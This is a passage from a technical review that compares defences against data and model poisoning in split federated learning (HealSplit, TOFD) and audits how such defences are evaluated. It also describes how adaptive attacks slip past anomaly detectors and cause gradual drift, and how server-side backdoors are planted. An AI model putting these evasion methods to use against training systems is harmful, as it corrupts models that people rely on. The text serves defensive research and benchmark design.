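| Triggers inserted into embeddings at test time | No | In SplitFed, affect only the attacker's own predictions |
| Backdoors by the server | No | The server runs the defences, so it could switch them off |

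Input noise is still worth testing if the concern is a faulty sensor or an attacker who can alter a client's data but not its software. Server backdoors need a separate test suite with defences that run on the clients. Client defences that only monitor training would still miss some of these backdoors. In the Dullahan attack, which the survey describes, the server plants the backdoor in its own layers after training has finished.

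A benchmark should also include a backdoor attack in which several clients cooperate. *SoK* (2026), a review of distributed backdoors in federated learning, describes a standard attack in which each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger. This could defeat defences such as SafeSplit that check clients one at a time. A fair test would compare it with an attack in which the same number of malicious clients each train on the whole trigger, so that only the way they divide the trigger differs.

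Each attack needs at least two schedules, one that continues until training ends and one that stops early enough to measure recovery. The suite should also run each attack on both SplitFed variants. The survey reports that Gajbhiye and colleagues found SFLV2 significantly less robust to label flipping than SFLV1, so a defence tested on only one variant could do well only because of that choice.

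## One defence, two sets of results: HealSplit and TOFD

HealSplit and TOFD are SplitFed defences, each meant to stop the poisoning of inputs, labels, smashed data and client-side weights, alone or in combination. Xie and Lyu released HealSplit in November 2025. In August 2026, they and a third author published TOFD and retested HealSplit as one of the defences they compared it with. Both papers report results for a ResNet-18 network trained on MNIST with 20% malicious clients. Under label poisoning, HealSplit reached 96.72% accuracy in the first paper and 67.17% in the second.

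### How HealSplit works

Both defences run on the main server and inspect the smashed data before the server-side model trains on them. Xie and Lyu argue that this is the natural place to check for poison in SplitFed, because most kinds pass through it whatever their origin. They observed that poisoned smashed data tend to form tight clusters with few links to honest data. HealSplit looks for such clusters and replaces the points in them.

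1. The server treats each smashed data point z as a node in a graph. It links two points if each is among the other's nearest neighbours, with weight exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²), where σ is the median distance in the graph. Two points at the median distance get a weight of 0.61, and two points twice as far apart get 0.14.
2. The server gives each point an anomaly score using personalised PageRank, a relative of the method Google developed for ranking web pages. Each point k repeatedly collects score from its neighbours: rₖ ← α Σ (r_w / m_w) + (1 − α)vₖ. Here m_w is the number of links that neighbour w has, vₖ is a fixed allowance for point k, and α balances the two terms.
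3. The server estimates how the scores are distributed and sets a threshold where scores are rarest, or at a chosen percentile if that is lower. It marks the points below the threshold as poisoned.
4. It trains a generative adversarial network on the points it judged clean. This is a pair of networks in which one produces imitations and the other tries to tell them from the real thing.
5. A smaller "student" model checks the imitations. One of them replaces a poisoned point only if the student classifies it confidently and with the right label.

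The student learns by distillation, which means it learns to imitate the outputs of other models, in this case two teachers. One teacher learns from the smashed data that passed the check. The other learns to identify whether each point is poisoned, which client sent it and which class it belongs to, so that the student also learns the patterns of the attack.

The choice of the allowance v can affect whether HealSplit detects a poisoned cluster. Suppose the cluster is cut off from all other points and each of its members has the same number of links. If v is the same for every point, the scores in the cluster settle at exactly v, the average for the whole graph, and the cluster passes as normal. HealSplit can give such a cluster a low score only if v is larger for points outside it or if the server stops updating early. Xie and Lyu call v "personalized" but do not specify its values, so another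 team could follow their description and build a detector that behaves differently.

Replacing points has an advantage over deleting them, because the server keeps a full set of training data. The student model also seems worth including. When Xie and Lyu poisoned inputs and smashed data together on MNIST, HealSplit reached 93.88% accuracy, but only 74.38% without distillation. On HAM10000, the figures were 72.27% and 59.61%. The 72.27% is less impressive than it looks because about two-thirds of HAM10000 images show ordinary moles, so a model that always gave that answer would score roughly 67% on a test set with the same mix.

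### How TOFD works

In Target-Oriented Feature Decoupling (TOFD), the main server uses the labels to sort the smashed data by class. It then checks whether a client's data for each class resemble the other clients' data for that class.

For each client and class, the server compresses the smashed data and summarises them by a mean and a variance in every dimension. It then measures the Wasserstein distance between this summary and a running record of the same class. In one dimension, the distance between two bell curves is

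W = √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²)

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. If the record for the digit 4 has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2, and a client's 4s have mean 1.4 and standard deviation 0.5, the distance is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5.

The server flags a client as suspicious if its distance is more than three standard deviations above the median. It estimates the standard deviation as the median absolute deviation divided by 0.6745, because a few extreme clients barely affect this estimate. With a median distance of 0.2 and a median absolute deviation of 0.05, the limit is 0.2 + 3 × 0.05 / 0.6745 = 0.42, so the client in the example is suspicious.

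TOFD handles non-IID data by checking suspicious clients a second time. The server calculates how far the accepted group's summary would move if a suspicious client were added. It compares this with the margin perturbation, the largest move that removing any one accepted client would cause. If adding the suspicious client would move the summary no further than that, the server readmits the client. An honest client with unusual data, such as odd handwriting, therefore has a fair chance of passing.

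The server assumes that the clients it still excludes are attacking that class. It keeps their samples that lie within a cut-off distance of the record and drops the rest. The cut-off is Q₃ + (1 + s) × IQR, where Q₃ is the upper quartile of the accepted samples' distances and IQR is the range of the middle half. The value of s runs from 0 for the class with the smallest margin perturbation to 1 for the class with the largest. If Q₃ = 4 and IQR = 2, the cut-off is 6 for a uniform class (s = 0) and 8 for a varied one (s = 1).

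The server also uses the dropped samples to train a "guidance" model, which learns the behaviour the attacker wants. The server-side model then trains on the kept samples, with an extra loss term that pushes its predictions on the dropped samples away from the guidance model's. This is the decoupling in TOFD's name, although it contributes the least. In the ablation study on evenly distributed MNIST, TOFD reached 85.81% accuracy, or 84.39% without the decoupling term. When the server discarded malicious clients entirely instead of filtering their samples, accuracy fell to 77.20%. That 8.6-point gap is the best evidence for Xie and colleagues' design and supports their argument that a suspected client still has useful data.

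They also designed TOFD to need less computation than HealSplit, which has to inspect every class and train a generator. But they report only the detection rate for malicious samples, not the false-positive rate for honest ones.

Neither defence filters the weights that clients upload to the fed server. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that malicious client-side models can still contaminate the average, and they added the decoupling term partly for this reason. The term changes the training loss but does not protect the average. Yet both defences score well against weight poisoning. Perhaps the server-side model learns to compensate for slightly corrupted client layers, but neither paper tests this.

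### The same cells in two tables

Both papers report MNIST accuracy for the same ten methods under the same seven attacks, which gives 70 pairs of results. In 40 of these pairs, the two accuracies differ by more than ten percentage points. The table shows five of the methods. Each cell gives the accuracy that Xie and Lyu reported, followed by the accuracy that Xie and colleagues reported for evenly distributed data. FedAvg is the undefended baseline.

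| What the attackers poison | FedAvg | Median | Krum | DnC | HealSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.90 → 95.58 | 93.84 → 92.31 | 96.66 → 93.92 | 97.27 → 94.91 | 97.17 → 95.50 |
| Inputs | 10.12 → 10.73 | 46.42 → 88.85 | 76.77 → 91.96 | 80.58 → 11.48 | 96.86 → 91.28 |
| Weights | 44.74 → 18.56 | 62.90 → 89.34 | 15.91 → 91.83 | 82.18 → 91.04 | 95.99 → 91.86 |
| Smashed data | 96.90 → 91.87 | 68.57 → 75.13 | 71.62 → 77.91 | 95.33 → 79.04 | 96.75 → 93.59 |
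| Labels | 79.23 → 60.02 | 80.44 → 83.00 | 82.95 → 89.80 | 80.43 → 66.50 | 96.72 → 67.17 |
| Inputs and smashed data | 9.19 → 10.69 | 11.45 → 75.94 | 70.48 → 78.90 | 76.34 → 10.62 | 93.88 → 80.34 |
| Weights and smashed data | 68.22 → 65.72 | 46.64 → 74.74 | 76.20 → 84.29 | 78.82 → 91.30 | 92.44 → 88.19 |
| Labels and smashed data | 64.82 → 43.01 | 59.86 → 76.34 | 70.68 → 78.45 | 75.33 → 76.51 | 93.88 → 49.53 |

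Someone choosing between Krum and DnC would draw opposite conclusions from the two papers. Under weight poisoning, Krum scored 15.91%, close to guessing, in the first paper and 91.83% in the second. Under input poisoning, DnC scored 80.58% in the first and 11.48% in the second. Under every attack, the median and Krum did better in the second paper than in the first, and HealSplit did worse.

These changes are far too large to be chance variation between runs. In the first paper, the standard deviation was 0.64 points for HealSplit under label poisoning, 1.32 for DnC under input poisoning and 4.86 for Krum under weight poisoning. Without an attack, all five methods are within three points of their earlier accuracy, so the changes also can't be explained by one system learning the digits badly.

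HealSplit's accuracy and its lead over the undefended baseline, plain averaging, were both lower in the second paper than in the first. The lead fell from 17.5 points to 7.2 under label poisoning, and from 29.1 points to 6.5 when attackers poisoned labels and smashed data together.

### What might explain the differences

Several settings changed at once, and no experiment in either paper shows which of them caused the differences.

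| Setting for MNIST | HealSplit paper | TOFD paper |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 10 | 100 |
| Malicious clients | 2 | 20 |
| Training epochs | 100 | 300 |
| Batch size | 64 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Attacker's learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cut layer | Not stated | Not stated |

The missing cut layer is a serious gap because Khan and colleagues had found that the same attack can be nearly harmless at an early cut and very damaging at a late one. They also pointed out that moving the cut changes the number of dimensions in the smashed data, which both HealSplit and TOFD use to detect attacks. The attack formulas also don't specify how the attacker chooses the perturbation δ.

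The number of clients is an obvious possible explanation. Xie and Lyu found that DnC became much less accurate as clients were added, which fits its collapse in the second paper. HealSplit stayed accurate in the same test, so the number of clients alone doesn't explain its decline in the second paper. However, Xie and Lyu's default attack poisoned inputs and smashed data, whereas HealSplit's largest losses in the second paper came when attackers poisoned labels.

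The design of HealSplit's detector may explain those losses. The links in its graph depend on distances between smashed data, not labels. If a client labels a 3 as a 4 but otherwise follows the protocol, the smashed data for that image still sit among the honest 3s. TOFD would compare the same point with the 4s, where it is out of place, which is consistent with TOFD's score of 92.69% under label poisoning.

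One possible explanation for HealSplit's original 96.72% is that a client that trains on wrong labels gradually changes its own layers, so its smashed data start to look unusual. If the 60,000 training images were divided equally, each client had about 6,000 images (94 batches per epoch) in the first paper and about 600 (five batches) in the second. A malicious client's layers would change much more in 94 steps than in five before the fed server averaged them with the other clients' layers. An experiment could test this by keeping 100 clients and increasing the number of local steps between averages.

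Tuning may explain some of the changes in the older defences' results. Xie and Lyu list a "Krum/Trim-mean parameter" of 10. This can't be a number of clients, because with ten clients Krum would then score each update by its distance to a negative number of neighbours (10 − 10 − 2 = −2). If it is a percentage, like the other shares in their list, the trimmed mean discarded only one value at each end, so a value from one of the two malicious clients would often have survived.

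The TOFD results contain a similar hint. Under input poisoning, the median scored 88.85% and the trimmed mean 10.28%. The median is a trimmed mean with the most trimming possible, so such a large gap would be surprising if the trimmed mean had discarded 20 values from each end. Xie and colleagues do not list the trimmed mean's trimming level, or any settings for HealSplit.

HealSplit's two creators are among TOFD's three, so poor reimplementation, a common explanation when a defence does badly in another team's paper, is less likely here. The team may have kept settings that suited ten clients, but they do not discuss HealSplit's earlier scores.

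### Attacks that do no harm without a defence

In the first paper, undefended averaging reached 96.90% accuracy under the smashed-data attack, the same as with no attack. HealSplit reached 96.75% under the attack. This result is not evidence that HealSplit protects the model, because averaging without a defence did at least as well.

The attack did lower the accuracy of some defended systems, by 25 points for the median, 25 for Krum and 77 for SparseFed, a defence that applies only the largest weight changes in each round. Under this attack, these methods evidently did worse than no defence. A plausible reason is that plain averaging dilutes a few odd contributions, while a rule that selects or discards updates can be steered by them. A table needs the undefended baseline next to every attack, because without it a reader would take DnC's 95.33% for successful resistance.

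The same attack was a better test of the defences on non-IID data, where the mix of classes differed between clients, because it did more damage there. In the TOFD paper, undefended averaging lost only 3.71 points when the data were evenly distributed, but 18.68 points, from 93.63% to 74.95%, when they were not. On the uneven data, HealSplit lost 12.42 points and TOFD lost 0.39, which is among the strongest results in TOFD's favour.

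Wu and colleagues' smash poisoning follows the gradient of the loss, but the smashed-data attack in these two papers need not, so a weak result for one version is little evidence about the other.

### Combined attacks that do less harm than their parts

Adding the smashed-data attack to weight poisoning often raised the model's accuracy. In the HealSplit paper, Krum's accuracy was 15.91% when attackers poisoned weights, 71.62% when they poisoned smashed data, and 76.20% when they did both. SparseFed scored 13.23% and 20.06% under the separate attacks and 75.24% under the combined one. In the TOFD paper, undefended averaging scored 18.56% under weight poisoning alone and 65.72% under the combined attack.

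An attacker who can poison both weights and smashed data can also choose to poison only the weights, so the best combined attack must do at least as much damage as the better of its two parts. The combined results in these tables therefore show the effect of running two particular attacks together, rather than the most damage such an attacker could do.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against altered inputs, includes a check for this kind of problem, in which evaluators verify that a larger perturbation budget always makes the attack more successful. The check needs some care in distributed training, because *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* found that a higher share of poison did not reliably make attacks stronger under realistic conditions, where attackers miss many rounds. Missed rounds can't explain the HealSplit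 results, because every client took part in every round.

Some combinations did more damage than a single attack. In the second paper, adding smashed-data poisoning to input poisoning lowered TOFD's accuracy from 92.92% to 85.81% and Krum's from 91.96% to 78.90%. But both papers test only three of the eleven possible combinations, all of which include smashed data. Neither combines weight poisoning with label poisoning, for example, even though each of those attacks did more damage to undefended averaging than the smashed-data attack did.

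### Does Krum beat TOFD?

Xie and colleagues report each defence's accuracy under attack and its poisoning impact, their term for the absolute drop in accuracy. Under input poisoning, which defence is better depends on the measure.

| Evenly distributed data, input poisoning | Krum | TOFD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.92% | 96.02% |
| Accuracy under attack | 91.96% | 92.92% |
| Poisoning impact | 1.96 points | 3.10 points |
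| Shortfall from undefended clean accuracy (95.58%) | 3.62 points | 2.66 points |

Krum lost less accuracy than TOFD, but it was less accurate both before and after the attacks. The results table in the TOFD paper omits clean accuracy, so readers have to calculate it by adding the two reported measures. For each defence, the sum is the same across all seven attacks, which suggests that the figures are consistent. TOFD is ahead by Cao and colleagues' standard, which is applied in the last row.

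TOFD had the highest accuracy in all 14 of the paper's comparisons, counting evenly and unevenly distributed data separately. In four of them, however, poisoning had a smaller impact on Krum or on PRFL, a defence that builds personalised models.

Poisoning impact also doesn't reflect the small loss of accuracy from using TOFD. On non-IID data with no attack, TOFD reached 92.48%, compared with 93.63% for undefended averaging and 93.28% for HealSplit. Losing about one point may be well worth it when attacks are likely, but the case is less clear for a group of clients that mostly trust each other.

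### Average or worst case

Designers of a benchmark that combines results from several attacks into one score have to decide whether to average them. The table gives each method's mean and lowest accuracy over the seven attacks, calculated from the two papers' results for evenly distributed data.

| Method | HealSplit paper, mean | HealSplit paper, worst | TOFD paper, mean | TOFD paper, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
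| TOFD | – | – | 91.1 | 83.7 |
| HealSplit | 95.2 | 92.4 | 80.3 | 49.5 |
| Krum | 66.4 | 15.9 | 84.7 | 77.9 |
| Median | 53.8 | 11.5 | 80.5 | 74.7 |
| DnC | 81.3 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 10.6 |
| FedAvg | 53.3 | 9.2 | 42.9 | 10.7 |

In the TOFD paper, HealSplit and the median have nearly the same average, at 80.3% and 80.5%, but their worst cases are 25 points apart. HealSplit fell to 49.53% when attackers poisoned labels and smashed data, whereas no attack took the median below 74.74%. An attacker who knows which defence is in place will choose the attack that works best against it, so the median, a rule from 2018 that needs no tuning, was clearly the safer of the two in these tests. HealSplit would be preferable if attackers mainly poisoned inputs or weights.

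Another weakness of the mean is that it depends on which attacks the tester includes. Without the two attacks on labels, HealSplit's mean rises to 89.1%, ahead of Krum's 85.0% and the median's 80.8%, and HealSplit moves from fifth place to second. A separate experiment in the same paper varied the share of malicious clients from 5% to 25%, using only the combined attack on inputs and smashed data. HealSplit came second to TOFD at every level, but those results don't show its poor performance against attacks on labels.

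Researchers studying test-time attacks use a stricter worst-case measure. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) suggests running many attacks and counting the most successful one for each image. This makes sense when the model is fixed and the attacker can choose a different attack for each image. In poisoning, each attack produces a different model, and the attacker must commit to one attack before training ends. The closest equivalent is therefore the lowest accuracy under any single attack.

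A worst-case result is only as informative as the attacks used to find it. HealSplit's worst case was 92.4% in its own paper and 49.5% in the next, although the seven attacks had the same names in both. Because the worst case rests on a single result, a tester should repeat that run more often than the others. All the figures in the table come from MNIST, which *Decoding FL Defenses* describes as intrinsically robust to poisoning, so the worst cases could well be lower on a harder dataset.

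### One adaptive attack each

Unlike many evaluations, both papers include an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. Each attack targets an important part of that defence.

Against HealSplit, the attacker chooses poisoned smashed data whose anomaly scores are close to those of clean data. Poison that passes the first check then contaminates the generator and the student, which are both trained as if the accepted data were clean. Xie and Lyu report that accuracy fell noticeably, but HealSplit still outperformed the strongest older defences on several datasets.

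The attack on TOFD exploits the second hearing. The attacker keeps its influence on the accepted group within the margin perturbation, so the server treats the poison as ordinary variation between clients. The poison then accumulates as the servers average the models. Xie and colleagues found that TOFD still outperformed the strongest baselines on all five of their datasets.

Outperforming other defences under an adaptive attack is a weak test of TOFD. The attack was built for TOFD, so the comparison doesn't show how the other defences would do against attacks designed for them. It is more useful to compare the adaptive attack with other attacks on TOFD. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises checking that the adaptive attack does more damage than any other. If it doesn't, the attacker has probably not found the defence's weakest point.

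HealSplit's history suggests that this is what happened. The adaptive attack used to test it focused on hiding unusual smashed data. In the TOFD experiments, an ordinary attack on labels and smashed data, designed without knowledge of HealSplit, brought it down to 49.53%. The settings had changed, so this doesn't prove that the same attack would have worked in the original experiment. But HealSplit's graph ignores labels, and an adaptive attacker who had noticed this would have tried attacking them first.

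Both papers leave other attacks untested. An attacker could get past HealSplit's graph and also mislead its student, so that the student accepts bad substitutes. Against TOFD, an attacker could target the sample cut-off as well as the margin perturbation, or send misleading samples that it expects the server to drop, because the guidance model learns from the dropped samples.

An attacker could also shift TOFD's record of a class gradually, because TOFD updates the record of every class after each round, giving the newly accepted data a weight of 0.2. Suppose honest features average 0, attackers supply a fifth of the accepted data, and the server accepts anything within a distance r of its record g. If the attackers always send g + r, the record drifts towards the point where it equals the average of the accepted data, so g = 0.2(g + r), which gives g = 0.25r. They can then send 1.25r, a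 quarter more than at the start. In this simple model the drift stops there, because honest data keep pulling the record back. In SplitFed it might go further, since poison that reaches the shared client-side layers also changes the honest clients' features.

A single failed attempt to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the published defences against altered test inputs that they examined, although the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks need careful tuning by hand. This probably applies to poisoning too, where each attempt takes more computation because it requires training a new model.

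### Claims to be first

Xie and Lyu call HealSplit "the first unified defense framework tailored for SFL". Xie and colleagues describe TOFD as the first to systematically combine fine-grained detection with SplitFed training. Both claims are narrow enough to be defensible, but there were earlier defences for SplitFed systems.

Khan, Kumar and colleagues proposed DepoisoningFSL in *Federated Split Learning Model for Industry 5.0* (2022), more than three years before HealSplit. It cleans the data before training. Each edge node, a computer close to the devices that collect the data, trains three simple models in turn: nearest neighbours, linear regression and a random forest. It uses their predictions to correct the labels, then takes a vote. This could help an honest node that has received bad data, but a malicious client could skip the cleaning. DepoisoningFSL therefore addresses a milder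 threat than HealSplit.

*Federated Split Learning Model for Industry 5.0* evaluates DepoisoningFSL on four small tables of medical and sensor data instead of images. With a quarter of the data poisoned, DepoisoningFSL reached 80% accuracy on a heart-disease dataset, while an older label-cleaning method reached 75.75%. The diabetes results probably contain a copying error. Accuracy falls steadily from 84.11% with clean data to 75.91% at 20% poisoning, but at 25% it and the other three measures return to exactly their clean values.

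A closer predecessor is the filter for malicious smashed data in *Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, published a year before HealSplit. Both later papers cite that study, but neither includes its filter among the baselines. The "ten state-of-the-art defenses" that HealSplit outperformed are nine methods from federated learning and plain averaging, which is not a defence. Beating them shows that inspecting smashed data can work better than adapting older aggregation rules. It is still unknown whether HealSplit's graph, generator and two teachers improve on a simpler filter applied at the same point.

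## What audits of federated learning defences found

SplitFed researchers borrowed most of their baselines and much of their test design from federated learning. *Decoding FL Defenses*, published in February 2025, audits how researchers test defences in that field. Its five authors include all four researchers who made the fivefold claim about SplitFed (Khan and colleagues).

The audit covers 50 papers. It calls them top-tier but gives no rule for choosing them, and several appear in its reference list only as preprints. The percentages below therefore may not hold for the whole field. For each paper, the audit records the datasets, how the data is divided among clients, the training algorithm, the scale, the attacks and the kind of evaluation. It identifies one common mistake, or pitfall, in each of these choices.

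| Pitfall | Why it misleads | How common it is | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsically robust datasets | An easy task survives poisoning without help from the defence | About 30% use only MNIST | Tasks of varying difficulty, including language tasks |
| Homogeneous client data | Malicious updates stand out when honest ones are alike | About 50% use IID data | Real client data, or an uneven division of balanced datasets |
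| Slow-converging algorithms | More rounds give attackers more time | About 40% use FedSGD | Fast, current algorithms |
| Limited settings | Small tests hide costs and practical limits | Only 24% test systems with very many clients | Large-scale tests that also weigh the defence's costs |
| Naive attacks | A weak attack makes any defence look good | About 40% use simple attacks | Strong published attacks and an adaptive one |
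| Unfair metrics | Overall accuracy hides harm to some clients and classes | Only 4% evaluate clients separately | Accuracy for each client and each class |

FedSGD is a version of federated learning in which each client computes one gradient per round, instead of training for several steps as in FedAvg.

The audit's 30% figure for MNIST does not match its own list. Most of the listed papers (35) use MNIST, but only six (12%) use it alone. The 30% may come from counting dataset choices instead of papers, since MNIST makes up about 27% of the roughly 130 choices in the list.

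### Three defences tested again

To measure how much the pitfalls matter, the audit's team retested three defences: the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and removes clients whose updates keep differing from the prediction. FedRecover repairs a model after an attack. The server stores every update during training and later replays the training without the malicious clients, estimating most of the honest updates instead of asking clients to compute them again.

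In most tests, 20% of clients were malicious and used one of two attacks, Stat-Opt or Dyn-Opt. Stat-Opt shifts every weight by the same amount against the direction of the honest average. Dyn-Opt is the optimised attack that Khan and colleagues had used on SplitFed. In the table, the number before each arrow is accuracy without an attack, and the number after it is accuracy under Stat-Opt.

| Pitfall | What the team tested | With the pitfall | Without it |
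|---|---|---|---|
| Easy dataset | Trimmed mean, accuracy lost to Stat-Opt | Less than 1 point (MNIST) | Up to 50 points (CIFAR-10) |
| Similar client data | Trimmed mean, Fashion-MNIST | 88% → 80% | 86% → 59% |
| Slow algorithm | The model FedRecover has to repair, MNIST | 96% → 81% | 98% → 96% |
| Small scale | Plain averaging, Stack Overflow posts | Significant damage with 20% malicious | No damage below 2% |
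| Non-adaptive attack | FLDetector on MNIST, malicious clients missed | None | All |
| Overall accuracy only | Trimmed mean, CIFAR-10 with one dominant class | 68% → 48% overall | 52% → 27% averaged over classes |

FedRecover and FLDetector also did much better on easy datasets. FedRecover raised accuracy on MNIST from 80% after the attack to 91%, one point below the original model. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, its accuracy stayed 11 and 19 points below the original model's. When the team added slight noise to the data, FLDetector still caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on the more varied FEMNIST.

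The result for client data depends on how researchers make the data uneven. The table uses the Dirichlet method, which varies both how many images a client has and how many classes they cover. Another popular method sorts clients into groups with nearly identical data. With the grouping method at its most uneven setting, the trimmed mean kept 75% accuracy under Stat-Opt, compared with 59% with the Dirichlet method. Without an attack, the figures were 84% and 86%, so clean accuracy did not predict the difference. A paper that describes its data only as "non-IID" therefore omits a detail that can change accuracy under attack by 16 points.

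Unlike the other pitfalls, using a slow algorithm makes attacks look more harmful. This can still make a defence such as FedRecover look better, because it has more damage to repair. The comparison between FedSGD and FedAvg is not entirely fair, because the team copied the FedSGD settings from earlier papers but tuned FedAvg for high accuracy. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tuning.

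The audit also compared FedRecover with retraining from scratch with the honest clients. In one test where both methods used the same number of newly computed client updates, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy and retraining about 80%. FedRecover also needed about 200 gigabytes to store the updates from one slow MNIST run. A defence that repairs models should therefore be compared with retraining, just as a defence that filters updates should be compared with plain averaging.

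In the adaptive attack on FLDetector, a malicious client works out the update the server will predict and adds a perturbation about as long as the average prediction error. FLDetector missed at least some attackers in 30 of the 32 combinations of dataset, algorithm and attacker share. On MNIST with FedSGD and 20% malicious clients, it missed all of them and wrongly flagged 45% of the honest ones. The FEMNIST results add little evidence that the adaptive attack is harder to detect, since FLDetector had already missed every attacker there under Stat-Opt. The results also cover only detection rates, not the damage the attack does, which may be limited because the updates stay so close to the predictions.

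For the metrics pitfall, the team examined the accuracy of individual FEMNIST clients. The Stat-Opt attack lowered overall accuracy under the trimmed mean from 82% to 66%, but most clients were below 66%. This could happen if the clients with the most test data did better than the rest. The overall figure would then overstate accuracy for a typical client.

### Attackers in a production system

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, had earlier reached a more reassuring conclusion about federated learning in real products. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, whose Gboard phone keyboard uses federated learning to predict the next word. Some attack papers assume that 25% of clients are malicious. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control about 250 million phones to match that assumption.

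Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish attacks by the access they require. Data poisoning requires only false data on the device, and they put its realistic limit at 0.1% of clients. Model poisoning, in which clients send arbitrary updates, requires breaking into the device's software, and they put its limit at 0.01%. Earlier work on untargeted attacks used 20% to 50% of clients.

These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, so they are informed estimates rather than measurements. At the study's estimate of about $25 per phone, buying enough phones to make up 0.01% of Gboard's installations would cost $2.5 million, and 20% would cost $5 billion. The attacker would also have to pay engineers and avoid detection, and could probably make more money from stolen passwords or bank fraud.

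The table gives the accuracy of plain averaging with no defence, when the server picks a few clients at random each round.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. Their data poisoning results support this, but their model poisoning results do not. A ten-point loss on FEMNIST is large by their own standard, since they consider a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service. A later passage contradicts the table, giving FEMNIST losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning. In the CIFAR-10 and Purchase rows, 0.01% is less than one client, assuming the experiments used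 their default sizes of 1,000 and 5,000 clients respectively.

A bigger problem is that the study records the highest accuracy in any round rather than the final accuracy. In the FEMNIST experiment, the server picks 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, one of them takes part in about one round in 200, and there is about a 92% chance that at least one takes part during the experiment.

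Against plain averaging, the attacker multiplies its update by a factor such as 10²⁰. The study notes that selecting a single such client prevents further learning. Most runs would therefore end with a ruined model, but the recorded accuracy came from the rounds before the attacker was first selected. The operator could return to an earlier model, but only after noticing the problem. The result is therefore compatible with Blanchard and colleagues' proof that one malicious participant can control an average.

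The evidence that simple defences work is stronger. Norm-bounding shrinks any update longer than a chosen limit to that limit, then averages as usual. If a malicious client among 50 sends an update of length 100, it moves the model by 2 under plain averaging and by 0.02 under norm-bounding with a limit of 1.

The study tested norm-bounding, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, which averages several updates chosen by Krum's rule. Attacks within the realistic limits lowered accuracy by at most one point on all three datasets, whichever defence was used. Accuracy still fell by less than one point in most settings when 1% of clients were malicious. In a test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients poisoning the model, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum were unaffected, and accuracy with norm-bounding fell by less than five points. Norm-bounding also needs much less computation than Multi-Krum, whose computation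 grows with the square of the number of clients in a round.

Limiting how many examples each client could contribute also worked well against data poisoning. A federated learning server cannot see how much data a client trains on, but the main server in SplitFed receives every smashed data point, so it could enforce such a limit directly.

SplitFed tests usually make 20% of clients malicious, which is 200 times the study's limit for data poisoning (0.1%) and 2,000 times its limit for model poisoning (0.01%). The lower limit applies to attacks on smashed data and client-side weights, because the attacker has to change what the client's software sends. Most SplitFed experiments also have too few clients to test realistic shares, since a single malicious client is 1% of 100 clients and 10% of 10.

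### Realistic and worst-case attackers

According to the 2025 audit, weak attacks make defences look better than they are, while the production study found that unrealistic attackers make the danger look greater than it is. Both can be right, because the number of malicious clients and the quality of their attack are separate choices.

The 2025 audit also responds to the production study. Its team trained a language model on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with 342,477 users as clients and 50 taking part in each round. Stat-Opt did not harm plain averaging when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. This is even more reassuring than the production study, where plain averaging lost some accuracy with only 0.01% malicious clients. The audit still supports small-scale experiments, because many real systems are small, and recommends testing at both scales.

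The Stack Overflow result may itself reflect a weak attack. With 1% malicious clients, about 40% of rounds would include at least one, and one is enough to control a plain average. Stat-Opt failed in this setting, but a cruder attack with enormous updates might have succeeded.

Assuming a realistic attacker helps in deciding whether a defence is worth the accuracy it loses. In the production study's comparison on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attack, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy and Krum 46.9%. Using Krum would lower accuracy by about 40 points, while the realistic attacks lowered the recorded accuracy of plain averaging by less than 4. Norm-bounding and the trimmed mean both matched plain averaging at 86.6%, so either would be a precaution without Krum's loss of accuracy.

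The same attacker is of little use for ranking good defences, because all of them lose a point of accuracy or less. Testing against a worst-case attacker, who controls more clients and fully knows the defence, can reveal differences between them. When the production study raised the share of compromised clients to 10% on FEMNIST, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm-bounding, despite its stronger theoretical guarantees. Worst-case testing also provides a margin of safety if the experts' estimates are too low, for example because a flaw in a popular app gives an attacker access to millions of phones at once.

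A test therefore needs both attackers, and both should use strong methods, even when the number of malicious clients is limited to a realistic level.

### When 20% is realistic

Researchers call a system with thousands or more devices cross-device, and one with up to about a hundred organisations cross-silo. The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% apply only to cross-device systems, because in a cross-silo group of five hospitals, a single malicious member is 20% of the group.

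Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is impractical in cross-silo systems because participants such as hospitals and banks sign contracts and have professionals maintain their software, and an attacker would need access for a long time. They point out that large data breaches are usually brief and steal information without changing the systems. In this setting they therefore tested only data poisoning, with a small share of an organisation's patients or customers supplying false data, and found no effect even on plain averaging.

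This argument is about how likely an attack is, but a test of a defence has to assume that one happens. Even if hospitals in the group are rarely compromised, an attacker who compromises one has a one-in-five share. An insider could also alter one hospital's data or software. The production study's data-poisoning test does not cover this case, because it limits the share of malicious users, and most of those users' organisations remain honest.

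The same percentage is less plausible in a larger group, because 20 malicious hospitals out of 100 would require either 20 separate break-ins or a shared weakness, such as software from the same supplier. For a small group, it makes more sense to state the number of malicious members than a percentage, and to run tests with one and then two.

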